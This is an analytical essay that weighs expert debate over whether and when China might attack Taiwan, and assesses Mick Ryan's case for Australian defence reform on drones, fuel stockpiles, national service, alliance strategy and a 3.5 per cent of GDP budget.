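Dennis Blair, a retired admiral, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2026 that China cannot conquer Taiwan now and is unlikely to be able to soon, according to Bonzo (2026) in *Los límites del poder militar de China*. One reason is that Beijing has spread its military spending since 1990 across many goals around the world rather than concentrating it on an assault force. Blair commanded American forces in the Pacific from 1999 to 2002 and later served as director of national intelligence.

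Blair also thinks military technology now favours the defender. He says China can project power at sea about as well as France, Japan or Britain. Semafor's *China's limited defense capacity* quotes him accusing the army generals who dominate the PLA of "breathtaking ignorance" of maritime warfare.

As evidence, he writes that the Pentagon has run wargames over the past decade using both sides' secret systems, and that China was "consistently thwarted" in them, according to Domino Theory. China won some think-tank games that used public data. Blair says this happened when the United States responded slowly, or when the rules overstated the effectiveness of China's long-range missiles.

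Nobody outside government can check the secret games, and a game from early in that decade would have tested the defenders against a much weaker China. Blair's explanation of the public games also supports Ryan's argument on balance. If China wins those games because the United States responds slowly, then Taiwan's safety depends partly on how fast Washington decides, and Ryan thinks Beijing has seen Washington act slowly.

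Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, answered Blair in August with *The Risks of Downplaying China’s Military*. Shugart (2026) accepts that an invasion would be enormously difficult but denies that anyone can rule out its success. Blair treats China's shortage of amphibious vessels as the main limit on an invasion. Shugart replies that the PLA has modified civilian ferries so that amphibious armoured vehicles can drive straight off them into the water. It has also built self-propelled bridges for unloading vehicles where there is no port, and has practised with civilian landing craft.

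He then compares the two sides' preparations for American intervention.

| | China | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened aircraft shelters built in the region over roughly a decade | More than 400 | 22, at US Air Force bases |
| Hypersonic weapons deployed | About 600 | Very few |
| Drones | The world's largest producer | Taiwan proposes about 200,000 over five years |

China also has about 1,850 medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles and has been building more than 800 offensive missiles a year. Shugart notes that Taiwan's proposed 200,000 drones over five years equal about ten days of Ukraine's planned production for 2026. That comparison is a little harsh, since Ukraine uses up huge numbers of short-range drones along a very long land front, while Taiwan would mainly need drones that can hit ships and landing craft. But 200,000 is still few for an island that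 might have to fight without resupply.

Shugart makes the stronger case on hardware, where he answers Blair with specific figures. He has no comparable answer to the point about generals who don't understand the sea, and ferries full of armoured vehicles would still have to cross roughly 130 kilometres of water under fire. The evidence supports his modest conclusion that China has a plausible path to success, but it doesn't show that success is likely.

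For Ryan's theory, Xi's beliefs about his chances matter more than which of the two men is right. According to Focus Taiwan, the Pentagon judged in its December 2025 report on China that Chinese leaders were unsure whether the PLA could seize the island while holding off the United States. That doubt is mildly reassuring, though the purges may make it less dependable if false reports of readiness reach Xi.

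### 2026, 2027 or 2028

Much of the public debate dates from March 2021, when Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the region, told the Senate that the threat to Taiwan would become clear "in the next six years". People soon called the period to 2027 the "Davidson window". William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027.

In October 2026, General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, distinguished between an order to be ready and a decision to attack. Accounts often confuse the two. According to ChinaTechNews' *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026), he still treats 2027 as a deadline for his own forces but does not predict a war then.

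American intelligence agencies went further in March 2026, assessing that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) quotes their judgement that Chinese officials see an invasion as carrying "a high risk of failure". Presenting the assessment to the Senate, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said that China was still developing the ability to seize Taiwan by force. She expected it to work towards "eventual peaceful reunification", according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

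The Washington Times (2026) wrote that the agencies had minimised the threat from China. Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) notes that President Trump had himself been playing down the risk of an attack while in office, so the assessment suited the White House, though that does not make it wrong. The assessment's larger limitation is that it describes present plans, which a leader could change quickly in a crisis.

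Ryan has said that even a 10 per cent chance of war is high, which is hard to dispute when the war could draw in two nuclear powers. His warnings about when China might attack have shifted to later years. He warned that Xi might act in 2026. Xi had not done so by early December, though that does not prove the warning wrong, since Ryan said only that he might. In July 2026 Ryan told Taiwan's Central News Agency that Beijing might misjudge the situation and see 2028 as a rare chance to attack. SETN's *澳洲退將：中國「因誤判局勢」2028年可能攻台！提醒台灣自主生產無人機*, a Taiwanese report on the interview, adds that he urged Taiwan to make its own drones.

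Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, said in Canberra on September 9, 2026, that there was about a one-in-three chance that China would take military action against Taiwan by the end of 2028. *澳洲親中前總理示警中國犯台可能性提高 矢板明夫揭「台灣真正危險的事」* (張, 2026) gives his reasons, taken from a journalist's account of the event. Xi will probably secure his fourth term at the party congress in 2027, Taiwan will elect a president in January 2028, and the United States will vote that November.

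Rudd's estimate is compatible with the intelligence assessment. The assessment concerned an invasion in 2027, while Rudd was speaking of any military action, which could include a blockade, over a period that runs a year longer. But one in three is a very high probability to base on a political calendar. Taiwan and the United States also held presidential elections in the same year in 2012, 2016, 2020 and 2024, and China did not attack in any of those years. The difference now is Xi's age and position, as Ryan also argues.

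How tempting 2028 looks to Xi depends on whether he thinks time is on his side. *The War in Iran and Cross-Strait Stability* (Yoder, 2026) argues that he does, or should. A United States weakened by the war on Iran is less threatening to China, which gives Beijing more reason to wait, even though that weakness might also look like an opportunity. Ryan would reply that Xi, who is in his seventies, can't wait as long as China can. Yoder has the stronger argument about China's interests, but Ryan's argument is about Xi himself, and outsiders have little means of testing it.

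Altman (2026), in *‘Davidson Window’ Admiral Hopes He Was Wrong*, reports that Davidson said in November he hopes to be wrong, because that would mean the measures taken since 2021 had worked. He listed new American missile deployments in the Philippines, larger exercises with allies, and Japan's doubling of defence spending from 1 to 2 per cent of GDP. These changes are real, but peace would not prove that they worked, since there would also be peace if Xi had never intended to attack. Davidson now sits on the board of AV, a defence contractor, so he has an interest in which explanation people accept.

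### Deterring an attack without provoking one

Ryan wants Beijing to have no doubt that Taiwan's friends would fight. In the ChinaTalk interview, he defended tripwire forces as a way to tell China that if it attacks those troops, it will have to answer to their governments. He cited the American troops stationed in West Germany and Japan after the Second World War as precedents. He conceded that such forces "can be provocative at times".

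The German precedent is weaker than it looks because American troops there served alongside large allied armies and reinforced an existing treaty commitment. The United States has no defence treaty with Taiwan, so a small unit on the island would have to convey most of the American commitment by itself.

Secrecy is another difficulty, because a tripwire deters only if the attacker knows it is there. Ryan says that foreign help to Taiwan has grown but that governments will not declare all of it. But openly stationing American troops on Taiwan would directly challenge Beijing's claim to the island. The American agencies reported that Beijing already believes the United States is using Taiwan to undermine China's rise.

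American bases in Japan avoid much of this problem. They are already there, and China would have to either attack them, which would bring the United States into the war, or leave them free to interfere with the landing. Ryan's essay cites Toshi Yoshihara, an American scholar of the PLA, who found signs of a "penchant for striking first" in Chinese writing on the Pacific War. If China does prefer to strike first, the bases are a better tripwire than anything Washington could quietly place in Taiwan, but they are also likely to be among the first targets.

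Arms made in Taiwan provide deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. A stock of drones and anti-ship missiles can deter Xi whether or not he believes in anyone's resolve, and it threatens an invasion fleet far more than the Chinese mainland. The obstacle so far has been political, because Taiwan's legislature removed the drone funding from a 2025 defence proposal. Blair thinks such delays will not stop the industry in the end, but if Ryan and Rudd are right about 2028, the industry could develop too late.

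Any build-up carries some risk, because if Beijing sees Taiwan's defences improving every year, it may decide to attack before they are ready. Thompson (2026), in *Chinese Reluctance to Invade Taiwan and its Policy Implications*, warns that panic over 2027 could help start the crisis it is meant to prevent. The danger is greatest if China believes that waiting means losing the island for good. Deterrence therefore needs reassurance as well as strength, such as a credible signal that Washington will not back formal independence. Ryan asked in the interview whether the United States and China could accommodate each other, but he left the question open, and nearly all his remedies are about strength.

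Davidson's most practical proposal is to deliver military aid to Taiwan before an invasion. It follows closely from what Ryan thinks Beijing learned in Ukraine, because Taiwan could use weapons already on the island however slowly Washington made decisions.

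## What Ryan asks of Australia and other allies

Ryan directs most of his advice to his own country, Australia, although Taiwan has the most to lose from slow American decisions. He wants Australia to spend far more on defence and to learn from the war in Ukraine, though he warns that the Pacific will not resemble the Ukrainian front.

### Passing Ukraine's lessons through filters

In *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre*, written for the Australian Army's research centre, Ryan (2025) drew ten lessons from the war in Ukraine. They concern mass and national mobilisation, influence campaigns against whole societies, the quality of soldiers, networks that combine commercial and military sensors, uncrewed systems, cheap long-range strike, allies, adaptation, surprise and leadership. He then applied four "translation filters" to them: distance, physical conditions such as terrain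 and weather, politics, and the capability of the likely enemy. These filters substantially change the lesson about massed drones.

Drones would be spread more thinly in the Pacific than in Ukraine because the distances are greater. The front in Ukraine is about 1,200 kilometres long, while Hawaii and Guam are 6,400 kilometres apart. Ryan expects drones to saturate a few areas, such as the Taiwan Strait (for which American planners have a concept called Hellscape), with wide gaps in between. Large drones that carry smaller ones could cross some of the gaps. He also thinks uncrewed vessels and aircraft are probably the best way to move supplies west of Hawaii, because China would make crewed transports a priority target.

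The Pacific's climate and forests also make small drones less useful. Vegetation covers about 17 per cent of Ukraine, but forest covers 60 per cent of Taiwan and 88 per cent of Papua New Guinea, and leaves hide troops from cameras. Rain damages electronics, heat drains batteries and humidity weakens radio signals. Only about 30,000 of the roughly 4 million drones Ukraine makes each year are long-range, a ratio Ryan says will not work in the Pacific. If Australia copied Ukraine's mix, many of its drones could not reach an enemy unless a ship carried them most of the way.

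Ryan's points about alliances also apply to drones, though he does not list drones under politics. A drone that can fly 1,000 kilometres still needs somewhere to take off, and in much of the Pacific that means another country's territory. Asia has no equivalent of NATO, so Australia would have to negotiate access to airfields and ports with each government separately, long before a war.

The last filter, the enemy, is the strongest reason to doubt that drones help the weaker side. Ukraine uses Western satellites that Russia has so far left alone, but China has anti-satellite weapons and would probably use them, which would hurt long-range drones most. China can also outbuild everyone, so Ryan concludes that its opponents will at first need to find advantages other than mass.

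Ryan's method works well for drones, because it changes what a country should buy. It is less useful for choosing between lessons, because Ryan does not weigh the filters against each other and all ten lessons pass. He writes that the vast majority of the lessons he has reviewed keep some relevance in the Pacific, which doesn't help a planner who can act on only three.

### One drone battalion

Ryan wrote in the same paper that Australia's 2024 National Defence Strategy showed "a remarkable lack of learning from the war in Ukraine". In the Lowy Institute paper on learning, which the institute announced on 3 June 2026, he conceded that the government's new strategy, released in April, had partly corrected this.

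Ryan lists many weaknesses in the Australian Defence Force (ADF). It has few drones, no useful number of armed ones, and no counter-drone units at operational scale. Long-range strike and targeting get 8 per cent of capability investment over the decade to 2034, but the plan favours small numbers of sophisticated weapons. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and struck its bomber bases. Ryan then wrote in the Lowy Institute's *Ukrainian drone strikes show up Australia’s out-of-date defences* that Australian bases were "totally defenceless" against such attacks. He added that air safety rules stop units from experimenting with drones, so few soldiers see one on exercise.

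Operation Kudu, in which Australian soldiers help train Ukrainian recruits in Britain, best illustrates his complaint about culture. The instructors have been learning about drones from the recruits, but Ryan says the ADF has no systematic way to turn those lessons into doctrine or equipment.

In an early 2026 interview, Technology and Security's *Chaos and Interregnum*, Ryan said that each Ukrainian front-line brigade he visits has one or two drone battalions, while Australia has one for its entire army. His translation paper supports the claim about Ukraine, describing brigades moving from drone companies to drone battalions. The Australian figure rests on Ryan's word alone. He wrote in a later article that the army has no drone units in its battalions, brigades or two divisions, which is consistent with a single unit held centrally.

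Even if the count is right, it measures how far Australia is from a wartime army, not how many drone battalions Australia needs. It is also a count of units rather than drones or trained operators. By Ryan's own filters, a Ukrainian battalion would need different equipment to be much use in the Pacific.

The Australian Department of Defence (2026) said in July that the army is "transforming at pace". The April strategy put more money into drones, missile defence and stocks of guided weapons, according to an AFP report carried by Space War. In the ANU National Security College's *This is a big step forward on defence for Australia*, Rory Medcalf credits the government with speeding up work on drones because of Ukraine and the Middle East, but asks whether the scale and pace are enough. Ryan's charge that Canberra ignores Ukraine is therefore out of date, though his charge that it moves too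 slowly still applies.

### Cheap drones and the firms that make them

Ryan wants cheap drones to supplement, not replace, crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles. In his article on the army's missing drone units, he proposes adding drone platoons to ordinary units and a larger drone unit to each brigade. He would also convert one reserve brigade into an "autonomous warfare brigade" that would train operators, work with industry and carry out long-range strikes.

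The hardware would cost little relative to the defence budget. Ryan's Lowy paper says a Shahed costs Russia as little as $35,000 to make, so 10,000 drones of that class would cost about $350 million, or A$490 million. Australia plans to invest A$425 billion over ten years, according to The Strategist's *National Defence Strategy 2026*. Even if Australian wages and safety rules made each drone five times as expensive, the purchase would take up about 0.6 per cent of that. Crews, radars and training would add to the bill, but money is not the main obstacle.

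Obsolescence is a harder problem. Ryan reports a warning from Ukraine's ambassador to Australia that technology that was state of the art three years ago no longer works against Russian countermeasures. Drones stockpiled in 2026 might be nearly useless by 2030. Australia needs firms that can keep changing their designs and expand production quickly, and those firms will not survive without steady orders.

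Ryan wants small companies to work much more closely with the military. He calls for tax incentives for drone makers, emergency purchasing rules that accept more technical risk, and an Australian version of Brave1, the Ukrainian government body that connects hundreds of companies with front-line users. In the interview, he blamed "probity zealots" for making officials afraid to talk to industry.

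Those rules exist to stop officials from favouring particular companies, and Ryan advises several companies that might gain from looser ones. He is right that speed matters, but under a faster system the government would need to publish who got each contract and why. Brave1 also has customers who find out within days whether a product works. Australia would have to create similar pressure by frequently testing products against realistic jamming. The Australian government has created a Defence Delivery Agency to get equipment into service faster (according to The Other Force, a Western Australian government site), but the agency is too new to judge.

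### What China could do to Australia

How urgent these requests are depends on what China could do. *Understanding the Chinese military threat to Australia*, a Lowy Institute study published in July 2026, found that the most serious immediate threats are attacks on shipping in the straits of the Indonesian archipelago, the cutting of undersea cables and sophisticated cyber operations. China can already do all three without striking the Australian mainland.

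Attacking Australia directly is harder. The DF-26 is the only conventional Chinese missile known to be able to reach Australia from land, and it can reach only the north, from artificial islands in the South China Sea. The DF-27, which has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, may already be in service. To reach Australia, China's H-6 bombers would have to use those islands or carry out a complex refuelling operation that China has never demonstrated. The study forecasts that China could have more than 1,000 intermediate-range ballistic missiles by 2035, up from almost none in 2016.

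These findings support Ryan's worry about the northern bases, but the $5,000 interceptors he recommends can bring down slow drones, not ballistic missiles. Dispersing and hardening the bases, which he also recommends, would help against both. Smuggled drones are a separate danger, and Ryan warns that an attack that damaged a visiting American B-2 bomber would be catastrophic for the alliance.

The study assesses only China's capability, not whether China would attack, how well it would use its weapons, or whether Australia would give in. It also notes that long-range strike is not China's highest priority, which lends some support to the view that distance still protects Australia.

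### Fuel, medicine and national service

Ryan's strongest demand is for stockpiles, because threats to shipping put at risk the sea routes that carry about 99 per cent of Australia's trade by volume. He says Australia is the only member of the international energy community that does not hold 90 days of energy stocks onshore, and he dismisses formulas that count fuel still on ships. He has the same worry about imported medicines and fertiliser ingredients.

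The government accepts the danger. In a speech published by the Australian Department of Defence (2026) in March, the Chief of the Defence Force called fuel resilience one part of a much larger problem with supply chains. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was in Asia securing fuel shipments when the new strategy came out two weeks later. Asia Times noted his absence and complained that the strategy only briefly explains how the whole nation is meant to contribute to defence.

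Stockpiles are expensive because they tie up money in storage tanks and in goods that need regular replacement. But they would help in any crisis that interrupts shipping, so their value doesn't depend on correctly predicting what Xi will do.

Ryan's proposal for national service is much less developed. He said in the interview that Australia will have no choice but to introduce it, and that people could serve by driving ambulances or fighting bushfires. Its purpose would be to connect 18-year-olds with their society, not to build up the military. Yet his translation paper argues that volunteer forces are unlikely to provide enough people for a large war. These two aims would produce different schemes. A year in the fire service might strengthen a community without training any drone operators, while military training on that scale would take experienced instructors away from the units Ryan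 wants to modernise. He gave no length of service, number of recruits or cost, so it is hard to judge yet whether the scheme would justify the study and work that young people would give up.

### Three and a half per cent

In 2025 Ryan argued in the Lowy Institute's *A 3.5% of GDP defence budget* that Australia should adopt NATO's new benchmark of spending 3.5% of GDP on defence. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, had asked Australia to spend the same share. Albanese replied that Australia would set its own priorities, according to Defence Connect's *Outside the box thinking critical to hitting 3.5% spending figure*.

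The government has since moved part of the way, with a defence spending target of 3 per cent of GDP by 2033. Space War compared this with an earlier forecast of 2.3 per cent, but that comparison overstates the increase because the new figure uses NATO's broader way of counting. Spending had stayed between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent for the seven years before the announcement, according to Strategic Analysis Australia. SBS's *Creative accounting or record investments?* reported that the opposition accused the government of inflating the numbers.

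The new money totals A$53 billion over ten years. Only A$14 billion of it arrives in the first four years, according to Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia’s National Defence Strategy*. If Ryan is right to worry about 2028, most of the increase will come too late.

Raising defence spending from 3 to 3.5 per cent of GDP would cost about A$15 billion a year in an economy of roughly A$3 trillion. That is nearly three times what the government's newly announced increase averages per year. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute pointed out in 2025 that reaching 3.5 per cent would require more borrowing, higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, and that neither major party had the will for it. Ryan acknowledged to his interviewer that Australians may have to pay more tax or accept less spending on things like health and disability support.

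Other critics object to setting a percentage target at all. The Point (2026) quotes the economist Greg Jericho warning that such targets are likely to lead to poor decisions and waste. Andrew Carr told SBS that Australia remains very secure and should first decide what problem the money is meant to solve. AAP reported that Chris Barrie, a former chief of the defence force, thinks the strategy overlooks climate risks.

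Ryan's own diagnosis partly supports these critics. He writes in his June paper that the failure to learn "is not a resource problem". If so, a department that spends badly at 2 per cent of GDP could easily do the same at 3.5 per cent. In its 2026 budget assessment, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute asked whether current funding will buy the forces the strategy calls for, and Defence Connect's *Cash?* (2026) summarised the answer as "a qualified no".

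Ryan has complained that the nuclear-powered submarines Australia is acquiring through AUKUS, its pact with the United States and Britain, will come too late to deter China and are leaving the rest of the force short of money. The submarines will dominate defence spending and will not enter service until the 2030s, according to Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy*. Ryan has also complained that inflation has cut the defence budget's buying power by more than 7 per cent since 2020.

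Still, he says his June recommendations do not require Australia to abandon every existing programme. With a budget of 3.5 per cent, it could keep the submarines and buy nearly everything else he wants. At 3 per cent it has to choose, and it would be sensible to fund fuel stocks, hardened bases and drones first, since those could be ready before the submarines arrive. Some of his other proposals cost almost nothing, such as an annual report to government on how war is changing, wargames for ministers, and promotion rules that reward officers who challenge accepted ideas.

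### An ally but no longer a guarantor

Ryan regards the United States as irreplaceable. In the interview he said that no other country could match the depth, breadth and length of its relationship with Australia, which covers intelligence and investment as well as defence. He claimed that American direct investment in Australia is an order of magnitude greater than Australia's trade with China. That comparison is loose, because investment builds up over decades while trade figures usually cover a single year. He argues more convincingly that watching an area as large as the Pacific requires an alliance, and that the region's security arrangements are built around American treaties.

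Ryan still doubts American reliability. Before the 2026 strategy appeared, he wrote that Australia's main partner "might no longer be described as a security guarantor" and would be more transactional and demanding. He has also raised the possibility of serious internal conflict in the United States. He wants Australian governments to decide in advance what treatment they will accept from Washington and how they will respond when it exceeds that limit.

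These positions are compatible, because a country can think an ally essential and still prepare in case that ally doesn't help. But there are limits to how much Australia can prepare, since it cannot replace American satellites or nuclear weapons by spending another half a per cent of GDP.

Ryan calls Japan a "first order partner" and says that Japan, South Korea and Australia must all significantly increase spending and production. He wants agreements on bases and joint rehearsals well before any crisis, and suggests that Australia study Taiwan's agency for mobilising the population. He also favours an Indo-Pacific centre for sharing lessons. NATO and Ukraine already have a joint centre for analysis and training, and the need may be greater in the Pacific, where forces are scattered across an ocean and cannot easily share what they learn. Taiwan, which has been unable to join large exercises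 with foreign partners for many years, has the most urgent need for such a centre, but admitting it would anger Beijing.

The government has responded to American unpredictability by seeking more self-reliance within the alliance. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) lists greater self-reliance over the longer term as one of its aims. Shoebridge (2026), in *The 2026 National Defence Strategy & investment plan*, counted one page on the alliance and no mention of the Trump administration. The government is probably being diplomatic, but its silence leaves Australians without the frank public discussion that Ryan has asked for.

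Roggeveen shares Ryan's doubts about Washington but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He sees no evidence that Trump wants to confront China militarily, so he questions the case for spending more to please the United States. He favours a more limited posture that makes more use of Australia's distance from China. Richard Marles, the defence minister, rejects that approach. He says the geography of Australia's security "lies well beyond our coastline" and the country needs a force capable of "impactful projection" (Australian Department of Defence, *Preparing for Australia’s strategic challenges*, 2026).

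The July study found that China would have difficulty striking the mainland, which supports Roggeveen, but could stop ships in the Indonesian straits, which supports Marles and Ryan. Australia could meet part of that threat with larger stockpiles, but these would run out in a long blockade, and someone would have to reopen the sea lanes. If the United States declined, Australia would need help from Japan and its other neighbours, because it could not manage alone even if it spent 3.5 per cent of GDP on defence.
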